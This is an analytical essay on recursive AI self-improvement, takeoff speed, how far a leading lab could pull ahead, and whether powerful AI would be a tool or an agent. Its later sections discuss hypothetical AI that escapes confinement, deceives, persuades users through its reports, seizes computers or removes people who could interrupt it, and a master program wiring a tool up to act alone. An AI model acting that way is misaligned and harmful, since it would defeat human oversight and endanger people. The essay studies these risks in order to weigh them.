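A laboratory could have a million AI researchers and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. How much the wait matters depends on how easily more thought can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. As a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips adds researchers, its research output keeps increasing if σ is above 1 but approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1.

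Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that with σ above 1, acceleration requires λ to exceed β, as in the simple model. With σ below 1, it requires β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

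The estimate of σ uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If laboratories can easily substitute compute for staff, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, well above 1.

But frontier models also grew during those years, and researchers may learn little about a large model from experiments on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run on models close in size to its largest. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.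 The second version therefore rules out an explosion, which the first supported using the same 27 observations.

Neither figure is very reliable. The weakest data are on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate put experiments at about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs at only 10%. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate is also fragile, since its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute.

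Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. If it did, each experiment would need less compute, so compute would limit self-improvement less.

A related difficulty is that some software improvements help only in very large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either the level of software or the amount of compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, better software raises capability until software also reaches 10. Capability is then 100, and better software cannot raise it further without more compute. Past progress seems to have partly followed this pattern. One possible reason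 is that laboratories expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it.

### Spurts that run out

Feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that is good at improving only part of the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total compute needed then falls by only about half. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its speed can at most double.

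*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many people who have watched these agents work think the agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new agent would bring a quick gain and then leave the harder work to people. Progress would accelerate only if better agents could take on that harder work fast enough.

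*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI that does research can improve. It can become more efficient, so that a laboratory gets more of the same work from its chips, or it can become able to do tasks that previously only humans could do. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. An AI that writes code very efficiently but can't choose a good experiment would still leave that choice to its human colleagues. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it cannot settle whether research would speed up overall.

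Limits on data and time could also slow self-improvement. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and a large training run can take three months or more. Laboratories can partly get around these limits by generating data and by improving existing models instead of training new ones. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would slow progress.

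### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback was already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more staff or compute. Two of the nine authors, including the lead author, work at METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems.

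They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI and others, they multiplied three quantities:

- The return to research, which they put at 1, because both the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it had roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of better software on capability, which they put at about 6.5 in the units of their model.
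- The effect of capability on research, which nobody has measured directly.

The product has to exceed 1, so the last quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

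They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold increase over 16 points is roughly 9% a point. The fourfold figure comes from a survey in which employees judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that they were between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points.

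The threshold is uncertain too. Other estimates of how fast AI software improves go up to tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold.

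An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on an earlier version of the paper, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is best read as a rough sign that the feedback was still too weak in mid-2026, though the shortfall is smaller than the errors in the data.

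### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence on AI doing AI research comes from the companies that sell the AI. The figures in the table come from the companies' publications or from surveys of people who use the systems. Some are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement. The chart of OpenAI's spending comes from a description by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models.

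| Measure | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times higher in spring 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Share of research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for a model tested in April 2026 | Anthropic |
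| Anthropic's AI research completed by AI with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Close to zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Workers' estimates of their own productivity gain | About 4 times at Anthropic, 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey | The workers |

The rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking. Chan and colleagues take it from a September 2026 post in which Anthropic reported on its own work.

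Even if the figure is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not an increase in speed. Suppose Claude took over 26% of researchers' work and finished it instantly. They would still have to do the other 74%, so they could finish their projects at most about 1.35 times as fast. At 80%, the limit would be five times. More code also does not necessarily mean more research. OpenAI's spending shows how much its researchers use the agents, not how much they benefit from them. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

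The companies' own tests of their models give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Outside tests are rarer. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026, and they made only small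 contributions. Because people had already optimised the program heavily, the test shows how agents perform after the easy gains have gone, which matters most for sustained acceleration. But it involved one small program and models that are no longer the newest.

### How far the claim of acceleration holds up

In 2026 many people said that recursive self-improvement had begun or was close, but they meant different things by it. METR found that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require that AI do all the work or that growth become faster than exponential. Some feedback clearly exists. Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, but even that would not guarantee acceleration, because each successor might take longer to build than the last. In a METR survey published in August 2025, the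 typical expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%.

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Their paper is evidence that prominent scientists inside and outside the laboratories now take the possibility seriously. It relies on the calculation of the threshold by Cunningham and colleagues, so it does not add an independent measurement.

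The Institute's claim that improvement would accelerate is more credible than it was in 2012, when it rested mostly on analogies. The central estimates of r are above 1, so it is reasonable to expect acceleration after full automation if small experiments can replace large ones. If they cannot, the supply of chips would soon limit progress, however fast AI systems could think. No measurement yet shows improvement sustaining its own acceleration, and the estimates of r come from a far smaller range of progress than the Institute had in mind. AI also contributed little to AI research until people had built systems that could do hours of skilled work, whereas Yudkowsky imagined self-improvement starting in a program with very little intelligence.

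## Whether the leap would be sudden and confined to one project

Recursive self-improvement could still take decades and involve every large company. The Institute expected a leap within days or weeks, inside one project that would leave all the others behind. Its claim about speed is separate from its claim about how far the leader would pull ahead of its rivals.

Two imaginary laboratories with equally good AI show the difference. Suppose a researcher publishes a new training method on Monday, both laboratories use it, and by Friday each has an AI far beyond any human. The leap is sudden, but neither laboratory is ahead. Now suppose nobody makes a sudden discovery, but one laboratory's AI improves by 60% a year while the other's improves by 20%. After ten years the first AI is about 110 times as good as at the start, and the second is about six times as good. The first laboratory has an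 enormous lead, although everyone has had ten years to watch it grow.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He accepted that tools that improve one another sometimes produce a burst of progress, but said that most bursts soon run out. He counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

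Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve one another, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the possibilities of the computer earlier than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of people who build and use it.

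Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial design choices or if competitors have very unequal resources. It tends to be small if information leaks, if everyone follows the same standards, or if firms buy from one another, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign for the next transition.

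Yudkowsky considered farming and industry the wrong precedents and looked instead to the origin of life and the human brain. Chimpanzee brains have much the same parts as human brains, but chimpanzees built no civilisation at all. A modest change in design had made a vast difference to the results, and AI researchers might come across another such change. He also pointed to single insights, such as Newton's calculus, that let people solve a whole class of problems. A project with an insight of that kind might not need thousands of small ones from other people. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did not change the brains of the people who used them.

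Yudkowsky had two reasons to think that the gains would stay within one project. AIs with different designs would store their knowledge in different forms, so one could not directly use what another had learned. And teams that believe they are racing for a great prize have less reason to share their work than Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that new technologies often start with a variety of designs and then settle on a common one, after which improvements spread easily.

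### What would come just before powerful AI

Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that in any field of thought, including the study of intelligence itself, he expected a team of humans and computers to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. Before anyone built an AGI, such a team might develop new ways of thinking about it that made the Institute's theory obsolete. He also thought that a person working with a computer might gain control of some other extremely powerful technology first. By both men's account, Tallinn agreed that this was possible but still put the chance of a hard takeoff this century "in double digits".

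Karnofsky's argument is mainly about who would be ahead. He accepted that machines can improve suddenly and gave the example of arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost overnight once programmers knew how to give them the rules. But if teams of people and machines come first, a machine working alone has to overtake people who already have very good machines, which is harder than overtaking the unaided humans in the Institute's scenario.

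Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broader version of this case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a real one. That weaker AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better AI that followed. A project that then built the better one would be competing with people who already had the weaker one.

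Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for their ability to do science or build machines, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. Human ancestors became useful at these tasks quickly once selection began to favor the abilities behind them. AI companies have tried to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should not miss a large, easy improvement for long. This explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans without implying that AI will make a similar leap. The argument depends on developers being good at spotting improvements, and Yudkowsky thought they often were not.

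Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. The takeoff would count as slow if output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again by 2035, but fast if growth went straight from 3% to 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a later debate between the two men, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

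The definition depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on how quickly AI improves. If laboratories went from today's systems to superintelligence in three smooth years, the weaker systems might not have time to double the economy, and the takeoff would count as fast even though no laboratory had made a sudden leap. Yudkowsky (2021) objected instead to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He called it disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to be further in the future. It comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

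### The record since GPT-4

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, is the best single measure of how smoothly AI has improved. The table lists some of the models that set a new record on it, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
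| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

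Most new records were small gains, with a median of about 2 points from o1 onwards. The exceptions are o1-mini and o1, two of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models had improved by about 6 points a year, so o1-mini's gain of 6.6 points equalled about thirteen months of progress at that rate, and o1 added almost as much again three months later. The record has since risen by about 14 points a year.

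Reasoning models are the closest thing in this record to Yudkowsky's single insight, and they also test his claim that improvements would not transfer. Competitors reproduced the advance within months, although OpenAI kept the top score until Google passed it in March 2025. On 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-mini, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.7, higher than o1-mini. Google's first reasoning model scored 136.2. Laboratories had also settled on very similar designs, as Hanson expected, which made copying easier.

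Hanson was less accurate about how AI would be built. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, and expected progress to come from accumulating a great deal of such knowledge. Language models acquire their facts through one general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they learn from text that millions of people wrote, so their knowledge did come from a large community.

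The change of pace is harder to date than the table suggests. In another analysis, Epoch AI placed the acceleration in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, and found that the index's growth rate had risen by 90%. The index also has no natural unit, so a steady 14 points a year might correspond to a steady increase in what AI can do for people or to an accelerating one.

The latest record might be the start of another change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend up to June implied a score of about 168 by then, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and her colleagues call it "just one data point". Epoch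 had also just changed its scoring method. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published earlier on Epoch's site, gives Astra 166 instead of 169. That 3-point difference for the same model is a reason not to read too much into a gain of 5.

### How far ahead the leader gets

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days, and that the 17 models that took it afterwards, by June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a company often replaced its own model. In Epoch's September data, the lead passed from one company to another nine times by June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

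OpenAI had the top model about 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026, though its longest unbroken run after GPT-4 was seven months, from April to November 2025. This is closer to the Institute's picture than the rapid turnover of models suggests. OpenAI's lead was also sometimes large. GPT-4 scored at least 5 points more than any rival model released in 2023, but later leads closed faster. In December 2024 o1 was more than 7 points ahead of the best released model from any other company, but R1 cut the gap to 3 points within five weeks. GPT-5.5 Pro was almost 6 points ahead in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 passed it in June. Some changes at the top came from gains smaller than the margin of error, so the exact number of changes means little.

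By November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within 5 points of one another on a separate index that also combines several tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI took second place with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 60. The leader can also differ by field. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering.

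Companies outside this group are not far behind. Some publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every record-holder in that period was American. Hardware is probably one reason for the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

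Tallinn guessed well about where the leaders would come from. When Amodei suggested in 2011 that Google or Facebook might change everyone's understanding of intelligent systems, Tallinn said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, with Google as a possible exception. OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, both began as start-ups.

A sudden leap would make it more likely that one project pulls ahead, because a lead of four months matters much more when progress is fast. If full automation made AI research ten times faster, as the estimate in the previous section suggests it could, four months would bring as much progress as forty months do now. That is slightly more than the time from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A company with today's modest lead could then have an AI far more advanced than its rivals' systems. Whether it kept that advantage would depend on how quickly the others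 automated their own research and whether they could still copy its methods.

### Sudden gains in single fields

The strongest evidence for sudden leaps comes from particular fields and benchmarks, because an average over 50 benchmarks can hide a leap on any one of them. An AI might go from useless to excellent at one task while its average score rises by only a point or two. If that task were AI research or hacking, the average would be a poor guide to the danger.

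Computer security is a recent example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June. This was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Some of the increase may be due to people looking harder, since Anthropic's partners were using the model in an organised effort to find and fix bugs. But the jump happened in the real world within a few months, and the gradual rise of the index did not indicate how large it would be.

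It did not give Anthropic a lasting monopoly. By November, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had broken into six recent versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The comparison is imperfect because GLM worked backwards from already published fixes, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

Progress in mathematics may have been even more abrupt. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, Zvi credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He says Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's brief account, but if the proof holds up, few people would call it a small step. Still, the credit went to a person and an AI jointly, as Karnofsky would have expected, and Zvi notes that Google was also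 producing proofs.

In an earlier case, in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and reached a superhuman level within about three days. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate, because a simple, general method had so quickly overtaken centuries of human learning. But Go, like chess, is easy to simulate, so the result is weak evidence about fields that depend on slow experiments.

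A sudden jump in a score can also come from steady improvement in the underlying ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which have to be right. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 12% of the time. If its reliability on each step rises to 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. This would look like a leap to somebody who tracked only completed tasks, though measuring single steps would have shown the change coming. Even if the improvement was gradual, the leap matters in practice, because a hacking tool that works 82% of the time is dangerous in a way that one that works 12% of the time may not be.

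### Why a smooth record does not rule out a leap

METR tries to measure AI performance on whole tasks with its time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in the spring of 2026. The growth has been fast but fairly regular. Epoch found that it sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the speed-up Epoch found in the index.

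METR's measurements work well for the years in which nobody expected a leap. They become unreliable above 16 hours, the range in which a leap would matter most, because METR has too few tasks of that length. If a new model could suddenly complete projects that take people months, the present tasks would show only that its horizon was above 16 hours.

Public scores can also miss progress inside the companies. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find bugs before its public release, and OpenAI limits its most capable security model to approved customers. A company that kept its best system for its own research would not appear to be ahead. The seven-week median covers only released models, and nobody outside the laboratories can calculate it for unreleased ones.

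The record is also short. If every new record-holder had a 5% chance of bringing an enormous leap, the probability of getting 17 in a row without one would still be about 42%. And the chance could be close to zero while people do most of the research, then much higher once AI can do all of it.

A smooth rise could still be fast. Astral Codex Ten describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. AI never leaps in this model, but governments would have less than one ordinary term of office to respond.

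We don't yet know whether Christiano was right that weaker AI would transform the world first. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Either the transformation is still to come, or AI will pass through this stage too quickly for the economy to change much.

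Yudkowsky can accept most of these data. He was still comparing AI to Fermi's pile in 2025, and in that comparison the record since 2023 covers only the layers added before the pile reached its threshold. The estimates in the previous section are compatible with this, since they put the feedback from AI to AI research somewhat short of self-sustaining. But the record so far would be the same if there were no threshold, so it isn't evidence that one exists.

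His claim that one project would pull away has held up less well. He based it on the difficulty of transferring improvements between AIs, but since 2024 companies have repeatedly matched one another's improvements within months. The leading project could still pull away if AI research sped up greatly while it kept its methods secret. That scenario is narrower than the Institute's, in which a small, unknown team could take the lead. It would probably start at one of a few very large companies that people around the world are already watching.

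## Whether the first powerful system would be a self-rewriting agent or a tool

The Institute and its critics also disagreed about what kind of program the first powerful AI would be. In the phone call that opens Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky objected that the Institute was counting on "a specific programmatic form" of hard takeoff, a computer rewriting its own source code. He thought a quite different program was more likely, which he later called Tool AI. It calculates and reports the best options but, unlike an agent, leaves people to carry them out. His usual example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than people can but doesn't drive the car.

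### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky emailed Tallinn a few lines of code on 18 May 2011 to show what he had in mind. The program, which he called the Google Maps AGI, works as follows:

1. The user describes a goal, and the program turns the description into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score.
2. The program goes through a fixed list of possible actions.
3. For each action, a prediction function works out what would happen, using a fixed dataset larger than any person could take in.
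4. The utility function scores the predicted outcome, and the program remembers the action if its score is the highest so far.
5. At the end of the list, the program reports the best action and lets the user explore its likely consequences.

The tool reports the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is highest, where D is the dataset, f the prediction function and U the utility function. Suppose a town council asks how to prevent as much flood damage as possible for $10 million. The tool predicts that a sea wall would prevent 60% of the damage and a restored marsh 70%, so it reports the marsh. If the councillors then notice that the marsh would cover a school playground, they can rule that out and run the tool again. An agent with the same f and U would do the same calculation, but it would start restoring the marsh instead of reporting the result to the council.

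Only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. Karnofsky expected programmers to write it by copying how humans predict. The code contained no instruction for the computer to acquire more hardware or change itself. The program might suggest these steps, but a person would have to carry them out.

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, but the tool then summarises the calculation, while the agent executes the action. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can build either one, and he believed that nearly all existing software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson, which had answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

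He also distinguished a tool from an Oracle AI, which he understood as an AI with its own goals that people keep confined and allow only to answer questions. A tool would not need confining because it would have no goals that could lead it to escape or deceive anyone. But it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried that somebody might use it to take over the world.

### Whether a self-improving program would already be useful

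Karnofsky's main argument against the Institute's version was that any program able to redesign itself would probably already be intelligent enough to use as a tool before it had rewritten anything. A program that rewrites itself needs some way to check whether a change is an improvement, and he doubted that trial and error could provide one outside games like chess. He reasoned that the programmers would therefore have to understand what general intelligence consists of and write that down as a formal standard, and that with this understanding they could build an AGI directly.

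He expected its owners to use it that way. They could ask it for cures for diseases or, if they wanted power, for new weapons, and a week's head start on everyone else might be enough. Either way, they would have little reason to let it change itself beyond recognition first.

Tallinn replied that a program able to cure every disease but unable to improve its own code would be a narrow AI, since programming is also an intellectual task. He also thought developers would use early versions of an AGI to build later ones, much as programmers use one version of a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, to compile the next. Karnofsky agreed that developers would do this, but pointed out that it describes people working with computers, not a seed AI improving itself alone.

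Karnofsky's argument is weakest where it assumes that people would have to understand intelligence before they could measure it. Recent systems have become better at programming through trial and error, which requires no theory of intelligence. But a program improving this way would still be a useful programming tool before it became a self-rewriting agent, so he could be right that the tool would come first even if he was wrong about how people would build the agent.

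### Tallinn's three cases

Tallinn sorted question-answering systems into three cases by what they could do to themselves:

1. The system cannot predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware any better than its developers can. Tallinn said he would not call this a takeoff.
2. It can predict them better than its developers, and it makes the changes in order to become more powerful. This is the path the Institute expected.
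3. It could improve itself but does not, either because it has no drive to do so or because something prevents it.

The Google Maps AGI belongs to the last case, which Tallinn considered unstable because anyone could connect the tool to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and performs that action. He imagined a master program that kept querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Another might request improvements to the tool's code and install each one, turning it into the self-improving system of the second case.

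Karnofsky admitted that writing a master program would probably be easy, though he wasn't sure how much a program that only sent data could achieve. He mainly argued that people would not want to write one. He had said earlier that connecting Google Maps to a car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". In 2012 he added that even self-improvement did not require an agent. Programmers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, which would leave them with a better tool.

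A reasonable person might still be tempted to let a tool act on its own if the tool itself recommended it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, considers a tool that looks for the best way to use its owner's money, energy and influence. The owner also has the AI, which may be more useful than any of these, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The tool needs no hidden motive to reach this conclusion. The owner could still refuse, but might be turning down the most effective plan.

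Tallinn thought competition would make refusal harder. If several groups had such systems, each would be under pressure to improve its system's predictions, make it wait less for humans and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but said the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win with or without self-modification. He argued in his essay that programmers who released an agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI. He thought the best protection would be security measures that stopped them. This is a reason to doubt the Institute's remedy, but Karnofsky concedes much of the danger in making it.

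By the end of their emails, Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance that the first AGI would be a tool and remain harmless, while Karnofsky thought something like that outcome was very likely.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In June 2012 Yudkowsky objected that the short program hid its hardest parts behind simple names, such as the list of all possible actions. Even Google Maps uses a search method to pick out routes that seem promising instead of examining them all. His example was the Rubik's Cube. A computer can calculate the effect of every move exactly, but it still took researchers fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A system that planned better than humans in the real world would have to invent its own candidate plans, and probably do original research and write new programs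 to find them. Its answer would then depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

Another difficulty was designing the tool's report to its user. The chess computer Deep Blue's full explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible games. If a program proposes a DNA sequence that produces a cancer drug, the user may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could tell the program to prefer explanations that people understand or like, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky warned that a program scored on the user's happiness might try to persuade the user to take drugs. So even a system that only writes reports can affect the world through them.

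He also disputed the claim that software normally gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, all without anyone approving each step. People notice the programs that offer them a choice and overlook the far larger amount of code that doesn't.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that programmers often build displays that make complicated calculations understandable. He supposed that the engineers who won a prize for improving Netflix's film recommendations had been able to see why their system recommended a film. Yudkowsky had used the same system to argue the opposite, because it blended 107 algorithms.

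A better answer is that an agent also has to search for plans, and its search can go wrong in the same ways, but nobody sees the plan before the agent acts on it. If the flood program has wrongly estimated the benefit of the marsh, the councillors have a chance to notice. Yudkowsky showed that giving only advice does not make a tool safe, but he did not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent with the same abilities. The difference in danger depends on how well people can check the advice, and checking gets harder as the advice gets cleverer.

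Nick Bostrom also warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently sophisticated search might itself need a plan, which might involve acquiring more computers or removing people who could interrupt it. If the software acted on that plan during the search, it would do so before reaching the stage of asking permission. This could happen only if the search could affect things outside its own calculation. Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011 that people routinely consider an action's consequences without performing it, and that he saw no reason a computer could not do the same.

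### Why users might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen accepted that people could build tools but argued that they would not stop there. The first reason is economic. A human who approves every step slows the process down. If approval takes half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Most customers also want a result more than advice. People ask for directions because they want to arrive, and many would rather not drive at all.

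Karnofsky had expected teams of humans and computers to come before computers working alone, and in chess they did. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the computer did most of the playing and the human picked from its suggestions. The human eventually became the weaker partner, and from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

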